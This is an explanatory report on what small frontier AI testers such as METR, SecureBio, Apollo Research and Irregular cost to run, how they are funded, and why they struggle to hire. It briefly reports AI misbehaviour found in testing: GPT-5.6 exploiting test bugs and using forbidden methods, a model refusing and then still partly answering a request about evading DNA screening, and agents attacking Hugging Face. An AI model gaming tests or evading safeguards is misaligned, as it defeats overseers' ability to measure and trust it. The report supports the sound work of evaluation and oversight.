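# What small frontier AI testing organizations cost to run, and how easily they can fail

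## What is a small frontier AI tester, and how is it paid for?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop these models and test them before release. A frontier AI tester is an organization outside these companies that examines the same models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. The case for outside testing is that developers have a financial interest in the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that the public is right to be sceptical of companies that assess their own models.

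Governments also run tests, for example through the UK's AI Security Institute, but several of the best-known testers are small private organizations, some with only a few dozen staff. Some are charities funded mostly by donations, and others are companies that sell their services. All of them depend in some way on the developers whose models they test.

### One evaluation, from access to report

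From 2 to 9 April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a US nonprofit that works on biological risks, access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of its then-unreleased model GPT-5.5. OpenAI's biological content filter was off throughout, because blocking hazardous questions would have hidden what the model could do without the filter.

A week leaves little time to write test questions, so a tester needs to have them ready beforehand. SecureBio had a Virology Capabilities Test of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, chiefly troubleshooting experiments. It had another test of 96 open-ended questions on very rare biological knowledge, which a grader marks against lists of points that an answer must and must not contain. Human specialists had answered many of the same questions, and their scores provide a human baseline, without which a model's percentage score means little. A model trained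 on the questions can score well without having the skill they test, so SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it never shows to anyone outside the organization, and its terms forbid developers to train on any part of its tests.

A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so SecureBio ran each set of questions about ten times or more. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any of the specialists who had taken it. SecureBio also ran agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or browser. One task was to write the code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Another series of nine tasks covered a protein-design project from planning to validation, and SecureBio ran these at least twenty times for the new model.

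Automatic scoring can miss what a model does after it refuses. On a task about evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out, the model refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts but typically went on to submit a partly correct answer, so a count of refusals would have made it look safer than the transcripts did. Three staff biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. SecureBio concluded that the model usually redirected dangerous questions to safer topics but might still help an expert to plan. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

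SecureBio published these findings itself. Under its rules, a developer sees a report before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but may not remove unfavourable results.

Testers don't always get such terms. In June 2026, METR (2026), another US nonprofit, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

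The same evaluation shows how much a result can depend on human checking. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model faced over 100 coding tasks, and in many attempts it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours when those attempts were counted as failures, over 270 hours when they were counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were excluded, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

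Some reports stay private. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one about the industry. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving the release of any of it.

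### Four testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It specializes in what AI agents can do on their own and, more recently, in whether developers could lose control of them. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported that it had around 35 staff in 2026. Late that year, METR's staff page listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff, so the total may now be a little higher. Nearly all its cash comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

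Apollo Research studies scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue aims their makers did not intend. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced its move from operating under a charity to being a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its money comes from clients and investors, with some continuing philanthropy. It has developed a product called Watcher that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports three people in a new San Francisco office, with a goal of more than ten by the end of the year, but gives no total that includes the London staff.

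SecureBio is a US charity founded in 2022 by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Besides testing AI models, it runs a separate programme that looks for new outbreaks in wastewater. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source to be treated with some caution, reports that the whole organization has about 25 staff and has received about $9.4 million in grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Grants appear to be its main income, but it also has clients. SecureBio (2026) announced work for the European Commission's AI Office, its second major government contract after one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

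Irregular is a for-profit startup that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. It was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. In September 2025 Irregular (2025) claimed "millions in annual revenue" and announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Unlike the revenue, the $80 million is capital, provided in exchange for a stake in the company's future profits. Both figures are a year old, and neither is a guide to how many people work there.

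### Donors, clients, credits and access

A tester needs up to four things from other people, and it is easy to run them together under the word "funding".

Donors give cash because they want the work done, and they expect no service in return. Clients pay for a piece of work. A client may be the developer whose model is being tested or a government. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. Free credits let a tester use a developer's models without charge. Developers charge for model use by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses a great many tokens. Access is everything a developer allows a tester to see and do: which versions of the model it can test, which safeguards are turned off, which internal documents it can read, and how long it has. The deepest access goes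 to an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer and can see and do almost as much as an employee.

METR accepts no money from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by the employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Yet it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from the companies, and it relies even more clearly on them for access. Twelve of the fifteen model evaluation reports listed alongside METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download and run.

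Donors could pay for credits if a tester lost its free ones, but they cannot buy access to an unreleased model, which only its developer can grant. METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that this dependence affected the design of its early 2026 exercise, including the option of a silent exit.

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks developers for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments outside the evaluation contract from any company it evaluates. SecureBio asks developers to cover its costs for some engagements and accepts nothing for others, and it undertakes to disclose in each public report whether it received funding. Under any of these policies,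 a tester still has to ask the developer for access to the model.

### The accounting terms

A tester's fixed costs stay about the same however many models it examines in a year. Salaries are the main fixed cost, followed by rent, insurance and security. Variable costs rise with each evaluation, and include tokens, rented computers and fees to outside specialists for a human baseline. The same work can be either a fixed or a variable cost, depending on how the people doing it are employed. SecureBio's biologists spent 22 hours on GPT-5.5, and that time was a fixed cost because they were already on the payroll. It would have been a variable cost if SecureBio had hired them for the week.

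A tester may spend an untied grant on anything within its mission, but a tied grant only on a stated purpose. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, has received both kinds, according to its donor list, *Funders*. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, but the $600,000 it gave in July was for computing and the $2.74 million in March was for a tracker of data centers. Tied grants can be very specific. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $18,550 to SecureBio for an online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests. A tester cannot use a grant like that to cover payroll in a month when it is short of money.

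In-kind support is help in a form other than cash. Free credits are the most important example here.

Usable reserves are savings that a tester may spend on any running cost, which excludes money a donor has tied to a purpose. Runway is the time those savings would last:

runway in months = usable reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly continuing income)

A hypothetical tester has $9 million in the bank, spends $1 million a month, and can count on $500,000 a month in continuing income. Its full bank balance would cover the $500,000 monthly gap for 18 months. But if $3 million of the balance is tied to specific uses, usable reserves are $6 million and the runway is 12 months. If a developer then stops providing free credits worth $250,000 a month and the tester buys the same model use instead, the gap grows to $750,000 and the runway shrinks to 8 months, even though the tester's cash income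 has not changed.

New testers often have no accounts of their own and instead work under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity holds a project's money and employs its staff, usually for a percentage of the project's income. This lets the project take charitable donations and run a payroll without first setting up a charity. However, the money belongs to the sponsor and must go to charitable purposes. When Apollo left its sponsor to become a company, it bought the intellectual property it wanted to keep at a price assessed by an outside firm, and the remaining charitable funds were meant to keep serving the nonprofit's mission.

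### What outsiders can find out

US charities file a public annual return, Form 990, which gives total revenue, spending and assets, and the pay of leaders and the best-paid staff. It also separates net assets with donor restrictions from those without, which allows a first estimate of usable reserves. The public copy does not normally name donors, and its figures are often a year or more old when released. UK companies file accounts at Companies House, though a small company may leave out its profit and loss account. A privately held US company need not publish accounts at all. A tester that changes from a charity to a company will therefore tend to disclose less, unless it chooses otherwise. The finances of sponsored projects are also hard to examine, because the sponsor files a single return covering itself and all its projects.

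Funders fill some of the gaps with grant pages, such as Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, which name the recipient and the purpose. Testers also announce large gifts. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for instance, puts METR's share at roughly $17 million of a $38 million package for a joint project with the research institute RAND.

Much less is public about the commercial side. Testers rarely publish what a developer pays for an evaluation, or what share of revenue comes from each client. Irregular's "millions" could mean two million or nine million. Free credits are even harder to trace. METR calls its own significant but doesn't put a value on them, and they may not appear in a charity's Form 990 either, because the form leaves donated services out of revenue. Even the existence of a relationship can be secret. METR's *How we protect confidential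 information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that apply to its funding and its dealings with developers as well as to its research. At the strictest level, staff refer to an unreleased model only by a codename. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

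## What do published accounts show about costs and reserves?

The most informative accounts come from METR, which does little besides study frontier AI and, as a US charity, has to make its tax returns public. *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity filings, gives the main figures from METR's Form 990 for the year ending December 2024. METR took in $13,639,155, spent $8,234,524, and ended the year with $5,404,631 in net assets (what it owned minus what it owed).

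METR's surplus for the year, income minus spending, was also exactly $5,404,631. The two numbers can match only if METR began 2024 with no net assets of its own. Some of the figures are hard to interpret because these are the accounts of an organization in its first year.

### Where METR's money went in 2024

Donations made up 99.7% of METR's income. The remaining $36,120 was investment income, and METR earned nothing from selling services.

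METR paid its officers and key employees $1,118,235 and the rest of its staff $2,962,402, a total of $4.08 million, or just under 50% of its spending. The other $4.15 million had to cover payroll taxes, benefits, contractors, computing, rent, travel and everything else, and ProPublica's summary does not break it down. If payroll taxes and benefits added 10% to 20% to wages, which is an ordinary assumption, METR spent between 54% and 59% of the total on people, before counting any contractors it paid to attempt tasks for its human baselines. About half is therefore the minimum share that METR spent on people. Computing must have cost well under $4.15 million, but the summary is not detailed enough for a more exact estimate.

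Form 990 also sorts spending by function. According to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a profile on a charity-rating site, METR spent $6.9 million, or 84% of its total, on programmes, leaving about $1.3 million for management and fundraising. This breakdown doesn't separate staff costs from computing costs either, since a researcher's salary and the tokens she uses both count as programme spending.

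The return lists eleven people whom METR paid between $141,577 and $243,560 each. Six of them also received a total of $457,601 from a "related" organization, presumably the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began. Beth Barnes, for example, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organization.

Because of that second payroll, the $8.2 million may understate what METR costs to run for a full year. The related organization provided 31% of the six people's combined pay, which is consistent with it keeping them on its payroll until about April. If it also covered METR's other costs until then, the $8.2 million paid for roughly eight months of work, and a full year would have cost nearer $12 million. This is a loose inference, since the other five people named had no pay from the related organization, perhaps because they joined later, and METR may have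 had one-time setup costs.

Spending per employee is also an estimate, because the summary doesn't give a headcount. METR paid the eleven people named an average of about $189,000, and at that rate its total wage bill would cover about 22 people. The actual headcount was probably higher, since Form 990 names leaders and the best-paid staff. METR's total spending comes to about $374,000 per employee if it had 22 employees, or $274,000 if it had 30. In either case, half of that was the employee's own pay. Both totals would be about 45% higher if the accounts cover only eight months of costs.

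### How long would $5.4 million last?

Dividing METR's net assets by its spending gives a first answer:

$5.4 million ÷ $8.2 million × 12 ≈ 8 months

This assumes METR receives no further income and keeps spending at its 2024 rate. At $12 million a year, the same money would last about five and a half months.

Even the shorter period may be an overestimate, because net assets can include money that donors have restricted to a purpose or a future date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, isn't a tester, but its audited accounts show how large the gap between total and spendable funds can be. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, MIRI had $15.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024, of which $6.3 million, or 41%, carried donor restrictions. A year later it had $12.4 million, of which only $195,310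 was restricted. Its net assets therefore fell by 19% while the money it could freely spend rose by 35%.

If donors had restricted 41% of METR's net assets too, METR would have had $3.2 million to spend as it chose, which would have lasted less than five months at its 2024 rate of spending. The real proportion could be much lower. METR's *Why donate?* tells donors that gifts made through the donation platform every.org are unrestricted, but large donors may set other terms.

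Net assets can include things other than cash, such as equipment, a deposit held by a landlord, or a donation that has been promised but not yet paid. A testing organization can't pay December's wages with a donation due the following June.

### Accounts of other testers

SecureBio is the nearest comparison, but its return combines AI testing with its wastewater programme. Intellispect's *Securebio Inc*, a page of data drawn from charity returns, shows that SecureBio had eight employees in 2023, took in $4.3 million and spent $2.9 million. It spent about $360,000 per employee, which is within the estimate for METR, but this may be chance because looking for viruses in wastewater has costs that AI testing does not. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, from a similar site, lists income of $7.3 million and total assets of $8.5 million for 2024. It also lists SecureBio's highest reported pay that year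 as $145,000, for the leader of the wastewater project, about $100,000 less than METR's highest.

Epoch AI runs evaluations alongside its research on AI trends, and its 2024 return is accurate but misleading. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces the return field by field. Epoch had income of $180,010, including $100,000 from services, and spent $84,231. It paid its four officers nothing, paid contractors $51,115, and spent $4,000 on information technology. Yet Epoch AI's own donor list shows a grant of $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving in April 2024. Most likely, a fiscal sponsor still held most of Epoch's money and employed its staff, while the new charity handled a few small transactions. Applying the METR calculation to this return would give a meaningless figure of nearly 14 months of reserves.

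Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, which Form 990 would not make obvious. Epoch's reason is that any gains would come when its work matters most. The risk is that a fall in AI shares would shrink its reserves just as donors who made their money in AI had less to give.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies and publicizes the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, has two years of filings. Siviq puts Palisade's spending at about $120,000 in 2023 and $1.5 million in 2024.

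Apollo Research and Irregular, both private companies, have no comparable figures. Any UK company in Apollo's group might file only a balance sheet.

| Tester | Year | Income | Spending | Year-end position | Source | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $13.6M | $8.2M | $5.4M net assets | ProPublica | Computing, contractors, headcount and donor restrictions; possibly less than a full year of costs |
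| SecureBio | 2023 | $4.3M | $2.9M | – | Intellispect | AI testing not separated from wastewater work |
| SecureBio | 2024 | $7.3M | – | $8.5M total assets | Grantable | Total assets take no account of debts; AI testing not separated |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | $0.18M | $0.08M | $0.10M net assets | Siviq | Omits a $4.1M grant, probably held by a sponsor |
| Palisade Research | 2023 | $0.67M | $0.12M | $0.55M net assets | Siviq | No breakdown of computing |
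| Palisade Research | 2024 | $3.2M | $1.5M | $2.3M net assets | Siviq | No breakdown of computing |
| Apollo Research | – | – | – | – | – | Sponsor's return covered several projects; a US PBC need not publish accounts |
| Irregular | – | – | – | – | – | Private company |

### Multi-year grants

In every row of the table that lists both income and spending, the tester took in far more than it spent. Because of the way charities record large grants, these surpluses don't show that the organizations are getting richer.

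Most sizeable charities use accrual accounting, which counts an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. Suppose a donor promises a tester $9 million over three years, and the tester spends $3 million a year and has no other income. Its accounts will show a surplus of $6 million in the first year and a loss of $3 million in each of the next two, although its work and financial security haven't changed. If the promise depends on a condition, such as finding other donors to match it, the tester records the income only when it meets the condition. A charity that uses cash accounting, as Epoch did in 2024, records the money when it arrives, so two testers with identical grants can report very different incomes.

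Two oddities of this kind affect METR's income for 2024, in opposite directions. One is a payment of $4,553,935 from ARC. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile on a fundraising site, gives its purpose as "program spin-off" and dates it to 2025. But Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* dates ARC's only grant, of the same size, to 2024, and says ARC's total assets halved that year. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, another fundraising profile, also lists ARC among METR's 2024 funders, with a largest grant of over $4.5 million.

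If the 2024 figures are right, a third of METR's income that year was a one-off transfer from its former parent. Without the transfer, METR's surplus would have been about $850,000 instead of $5.4 million.

METR's 2024 return also doesn't show all the money it was promised. METR announced that year that its share of the Audacious Project package was about $17 million, but its donations for the year totaled $13.6 million. If that total includes ARC's payment, at most $9 million came from the Audacious Project, and the other $8 million or more must belong to other years. METR was therefore less able to repeat its 2024 income than the return suggests, but it also had more money on the way.

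Epoch AI's funding is similarly uneven. Its donor list shows grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024, $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. Most of the 2026 total is a single grant made in October, and the list doesn't say how many years it covers. If it covers three, Epoch's income could fall steeply in 2027 even if no donor leaves. The end dates of a tester's main grants would be a better guide to its financial health than its income in any one year, but testers don't have to report them on Form 990.

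### Free credits

Form 990 may not include free credits, but audited accounts can include donated goods and services at an estimated value, and testers can publish their own estimates. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, is not a testing organization, but its *Financial Transparency* lists access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as a non-cash donation worth $120,000 in March 2026.

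An estimate of what donated tokens are worth can also use different prices. Suppose a developer gives a tester free use of tokens with a list price of $1 million. If the tester had been paying, it might have run fewer tests and spent $300,000. The developer's own cost of running the model would be a third figure. All three would be reasonable values for the gift, and each would produce different accounts.

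When a charity does record donated credits, it normally adds the same amount to income and spending as it uses them. Its surplus stays the same, but its cost structure changes. If METR had used $1 million of free tokens in 2024 (an invented figure), its work would have consumed $9.2 million of resources, and wages would have been 44% of that total instead of 50%. More seriously, a tester that relies on $1 million of free credits can have the same Form 990 as one that needs none.

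### How far the figures are out of date

A US charity whose financial year ends in December can extend the deadline for filing its annual return to the middle of the following November. Epoch's director signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025. In May 2026, 2024 was still the only year GiveRadar had on file for METR.

Palisade's accounts show that its net assets at the end of 2023 would have covered about 55 months of spending at that year's rate. In 2024 it spent more than twelve times as much, and at that rate the same assets would have lasted a little over four months.

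METR has grown less dramatically, but its 2024 return is out of date. Judging by its wage bill, it probably had between 22 and 30 staff that year, compared with about 35 or slightly more in late 2026. At the 2024 cost per employee, a staff of 35 would cost between $10 million and $13 million a year, or between $14 million and $19 million if the return covers only eight months of costs. These are estimates, not METR's reported budget, and they assume that only the number of staff has changed. But METR has found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, and longer tasks use more tokens and take more of a paid expert's time.

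METR's sources of income have changed too. It had no income from services in 2024, but it now has its contract with the European AI Office. It also names the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, alongside foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences. The 2024 balance doesn't include anything METR raised in 2026, so it can't be used to estimate how long METR could keep going today.

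## What does it cost to hire people who could work at a developer?

METR now offers new researchers much more than it paid the eleven people named in its 2024 tax return, who averaged about $189,000. In March 2026, its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed pay of $250,000 to $450,000. By June, the range in its *Member of Technical Staff* advert was $286,000 to $503,000, and in August METR offered the same range to people who would run its evaluations.

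Advertised ranges can mislead too. In May 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and another of its adverts went up to $555,000, but it paid nobody more than $243,560 that year. Some people may have joined late and received only a few months' pay, but METR probably made few offers near the top of those ranges. The advertised figures also didn't rise steadily, and an April 2025 advert offered only $158,000 to $276,000. Because these posts differed in seniority, the best evidence of a real increase is that METR raised the top of its range for researchers by 12% between March and June 2026.

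### Salary, bonus and equity

Developers usually pay researchers a salary and equity, which is a share in the ownership of the company, and may add a cash bonus. Employees typically receive the equity in instalments over about four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the remaining instalments.

On salary alone, METR now matches at least one job at a developer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a May 2026 vacancy for a safety researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from the company's models. The job paid $295,000 to $445,000. METR's range starts $9,000 lower and ends $58,000 higher, which is consistent with the claim in METR's *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies. One vacancy doesn't show what OpenAI pays in general, or what developers offer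 a few sought-after people.

METR's job adverts list generous benefits, including 21 weeks of parental leave and two catered meals a day, but no yearly bonus. METR and SecureBio can't offer equity, because charities have no owners. Apollo Research and Irregular are companies and can give their staff shares, but shares in a small testing business are riskier pay than shares in OpenAI. They would also give staff a personal interest in how much business the tester wins.

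The competition is less severe in some specialities. SecureBio's highest reported pay in 2024 was about half of METR's current minimum, but many biologists compare such an offer with a university salary. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), Celia Ford puts median pay for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000. But she notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, so testers can't assume that developers won't compete for people outside computer science.

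### One researcher for one year

Salary is most of the cost of employing a researcher, but a testing organization has substantial other costs too. The table gives an illustrative example for a researcher paid $400,000, which is close to the middle of METR's salary range. It does not show METR's actual budget.

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $400,000 | Assumption, within METR's advertised range |
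| Employer's payroll tax | $17,200 | Assumes 6.2% of the first $184,500 and 1.45% of all pay |
| Retirement contribution | $24,500 | METR matches employee contributions up to 8% of salary; assumes a federal limit of $24,500 on what the employee puts in |
| Health and other insurance | $20,000 | Assumption |
| Meals, commuting, training and similar benefits | $15,000 | Assumption |
| Equipment | $5,000 | Assumption |
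| Recruitment | $12,000 | $36,000 spread over an assumed stay of three years |
| **Total** | **$493,700** | |

The recruitment figure is based on a $21,000 referral bonus and an assumed $15,000 for paid work trials, travel and relocation. METR's December 2025 job advert, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered the bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate. If the researcher left after one year, the whole $36,000 would count towards that year's costs.

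The total is 23% more than the salary, and it excludes rent, computing and managers' interview time. At this rate, METR's 25 technical staff would cost $12.3 million a year. Scaling up METR's 2024 spending per employee gave $10 million to $13 million for the entire organization. That range is probably too low unless most current staff earn much less than METR now offers new hires.

### The gap that equity leaves

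Suppose a developer offers the same researcher the same $400,000 salary, plus shares worth $1.6 million over four years. The size of the grant is an assumption, since developers don't normally advertise it. The shares would add $400,000 a year to her pay, so METR's offer would be worth half as much as the developer's.

METR could close the gap only with cash. Raising one person's salary by $400,000 would cost it $405,800, including payroll tax. Doing so for all 25 technical staff would cost $10.1 million a year, more than METR's total spending in 2024. The developer can provide the extra pay much more easily by issuing new shares, which leaves its existing shareholders owning a slightly smaller part of the company.

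The gap also changes with the share price. If the shares double in value soon after the grant, the researcher receives $800,000 a year in equity and $1.2 million in total. If they halve, her equity is worth $200,000 a year. A charity that matched the higher figure would also owe a 21% federal tax on the part of her pay above $1 million.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a cautious applicant may count them at less than their stated value. A stock-market listing removes much of that discount. IBTimes UK reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was preparing to file for a listing as early as September, and put Anthropic's value at up to $950 billion. If the researcher discounted her $400,000 of yearly equity by 30%, she would count it as $280,000. After a listing, she could count the full $400,000, and the gap between METR's offer and the developer's would grow by $120,000 even though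 neither employer had changed its terms.

But a stock market listing by Anthropic or OpenAI can also help a testing organization recruit. Someone who has worked at the company for several years may own millions of dollars in shares. Once she can sell them, usually a few months after the listing, she can afford to take a job that pays only a salary. The hardest people to hire are therefore likely to be those who have just joined a developer, or are about to, and haven't yet received most of their shares.

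### Is the shortage one of money or of people?

METR, which Beth Barnes runs, has given two accounts of what limits its hiring. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR said it had to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depended on details of how they train their models and build their safeguards. METR was competing directly with the developers for these people, and the developers' pay was rising fast. It called the growth of its research team the main constraint on its work and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree.

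In an interview with Business Insider in early August 2026, Barnes said that METR could raise the money it needed and that the supply of talent was the real limit, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site. She would ideally have liked a team many times larger than the 35 people METR had. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months.

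These statements can be reconciled. Even in the donation appeal, METR lacked researchers, and money mattered because it helped to hire them. METR then raised more money and offered higher salaries, so funding limited its hiring less, but suitable people were still scarce.

However, the limits on money and talent are connected. A tester can nearly always attract a few more applicants by paying more, but it may then have to pay its existing staff more as well. If METR raised its offer by $50,000 to win one extra researcher, and its 25 technical staff expected the same increase, their raises would cost about $1.27 million a year including payroll tax, on top of the new researcher's own pay. An employer that says it can't find people may partly mean that it can't find them at a salary it is willing to pay.

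Whether money limits METR also depends on how much it wants to grow. If it matched the assumed $400,000 of developer equity in cash, each researcher would cost about $900,000 a year. With $71 million, it could pay 25 researchers for about three years, with nothing left for computing or other staff. Paying 100 researchers would cost $90 million a year, and money would again be a severe constraint.

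Barnes also had a reason to talk about talent in a widely read interview, since it could bring in applicants, and METR had a reason to stress money when it was asking for donations. Both statements may still be sincere. But in August she was talking about METR, which is unusually well known and had just raised money successfully. A smaller tester may lack both the people and the money to hire them.

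### Why testers want people from developers

A good software engineer who has never worked at a developer can do much of a tester's work. In *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for someone who can connect a model to its software, track down faults from logs, read transcripts closely and manage several evaluations at once. METR lists an understanding of research as desirable but not essential.

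Experience inside a developer matters more when the tester has to judge a company's own argument that a model is safe. METR judged such an argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

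METR found several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest risk staff could choose was "less than 50%", which could mean anything from 0% to 49%. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside Anthropic's report.

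An expert in surveys could have found some of these problems. It takes different knowledge to judge what an entry-level researcher at a developer does all day, or how much faster AI progress would become if models did all the engineering and people still chose the direction. Someone who has recently worked at a developer is more likely to notice when a company's answer omits something important. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so someone who left a developer last month is more useful than someone who left three years ago.

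In the same review, a lack of specialists limited how much METR could check. Anthropic had assumed that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in relevant fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### What conflict rules cost

People who recently worked at a developer often have a financial interest in it. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Most such policies make staff sell their shares in the company, keep them off work on it (recusal), or tell readers about the conflict. Each measure hinders recruitment differently.

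Requiring new staff to sell their shares removes the conflict of interest most completely, but it can be expensive for them. Suppose a recruit sells $2 million of shares and the price then rises by half. She has given up $1 million, or two and a half years' salary at $400,000. If the developer is still private, she may not be allowed to sell at all, and the testing organization has to wait, make an exception or lose her. Promising the shares to charity doesn't fully solve the problem, since she would still have a reason to want the price to rise.

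Recusal lets her keep the shares, but then the tester can't use her where she knows most. Suppose three people on a staff of 20 understand how developers monitor their AI agents, and two of them hold Anthropic shares. For a review of Anthropic, the tester would lose only two of its staff but two-thirds of its capacity in this speciality, leaving one person to do the work and nobody to check it.

Family ties are harder to deal with than a recruit's own shares, because she can sell those but can't make her husband sell his or leave his job at OpenAI. Many AI researchers live around San Francisco and know one another through work, so a tester that turned away everyone with a partner at a developer would lose some good candidates. A tester that required only disclosure would lose fewer, but readers would have to decide how far to trust its results.

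None of these measures addresses the job that staff hope to get next. Ford argues in Hashim's newsletter that experts may lose some independence if they merely think they have a good chance of joining an AI company later. A testing organization could bar staff from working for a developer for a year after they leave, but that would make its jobs less attractive to ambitious applicants, and such bans are largely unenforceable in California, where METR is based.

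### Who has moved, and why

Other researchers have since followed Barnes from developers to METR. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in late August 2026, although he had enjoyed the work and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he cited the "terrifying chance" that AI systems would cause immense harm within five years. At METR he planned to study how training produces dangerous behaviour and whether current safeguards are enough.

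Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible, because he thought they would change the companies' incentives.

Both men moved within weeks of Barnes's complaint about the shortage of talent, and shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure may have made outside testing seem more urgent. More people could follow them. In July, according to 金融界, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers warned in an open letter that AI might be advancing beyond human control. If 1% of the signatories joined METR, its technical staff would grow by half.

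Other names on METR's staff page suggest that it hires from several kinds of employer. Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI, and Rif Saurous was a researcher at Google. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, and Jean-Stanislas Denain came from Epoch AI. Moves between outside organizations don't increase the number of people who can check on developers, because the organization that loses a researcher has to find another.

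METR has also hired people without developer experience. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR says it hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. It credits candidates' interest as well as donors' support. Hiring such people widens the pool of candidates, but new graduates have to learn from the outside how a developer works.

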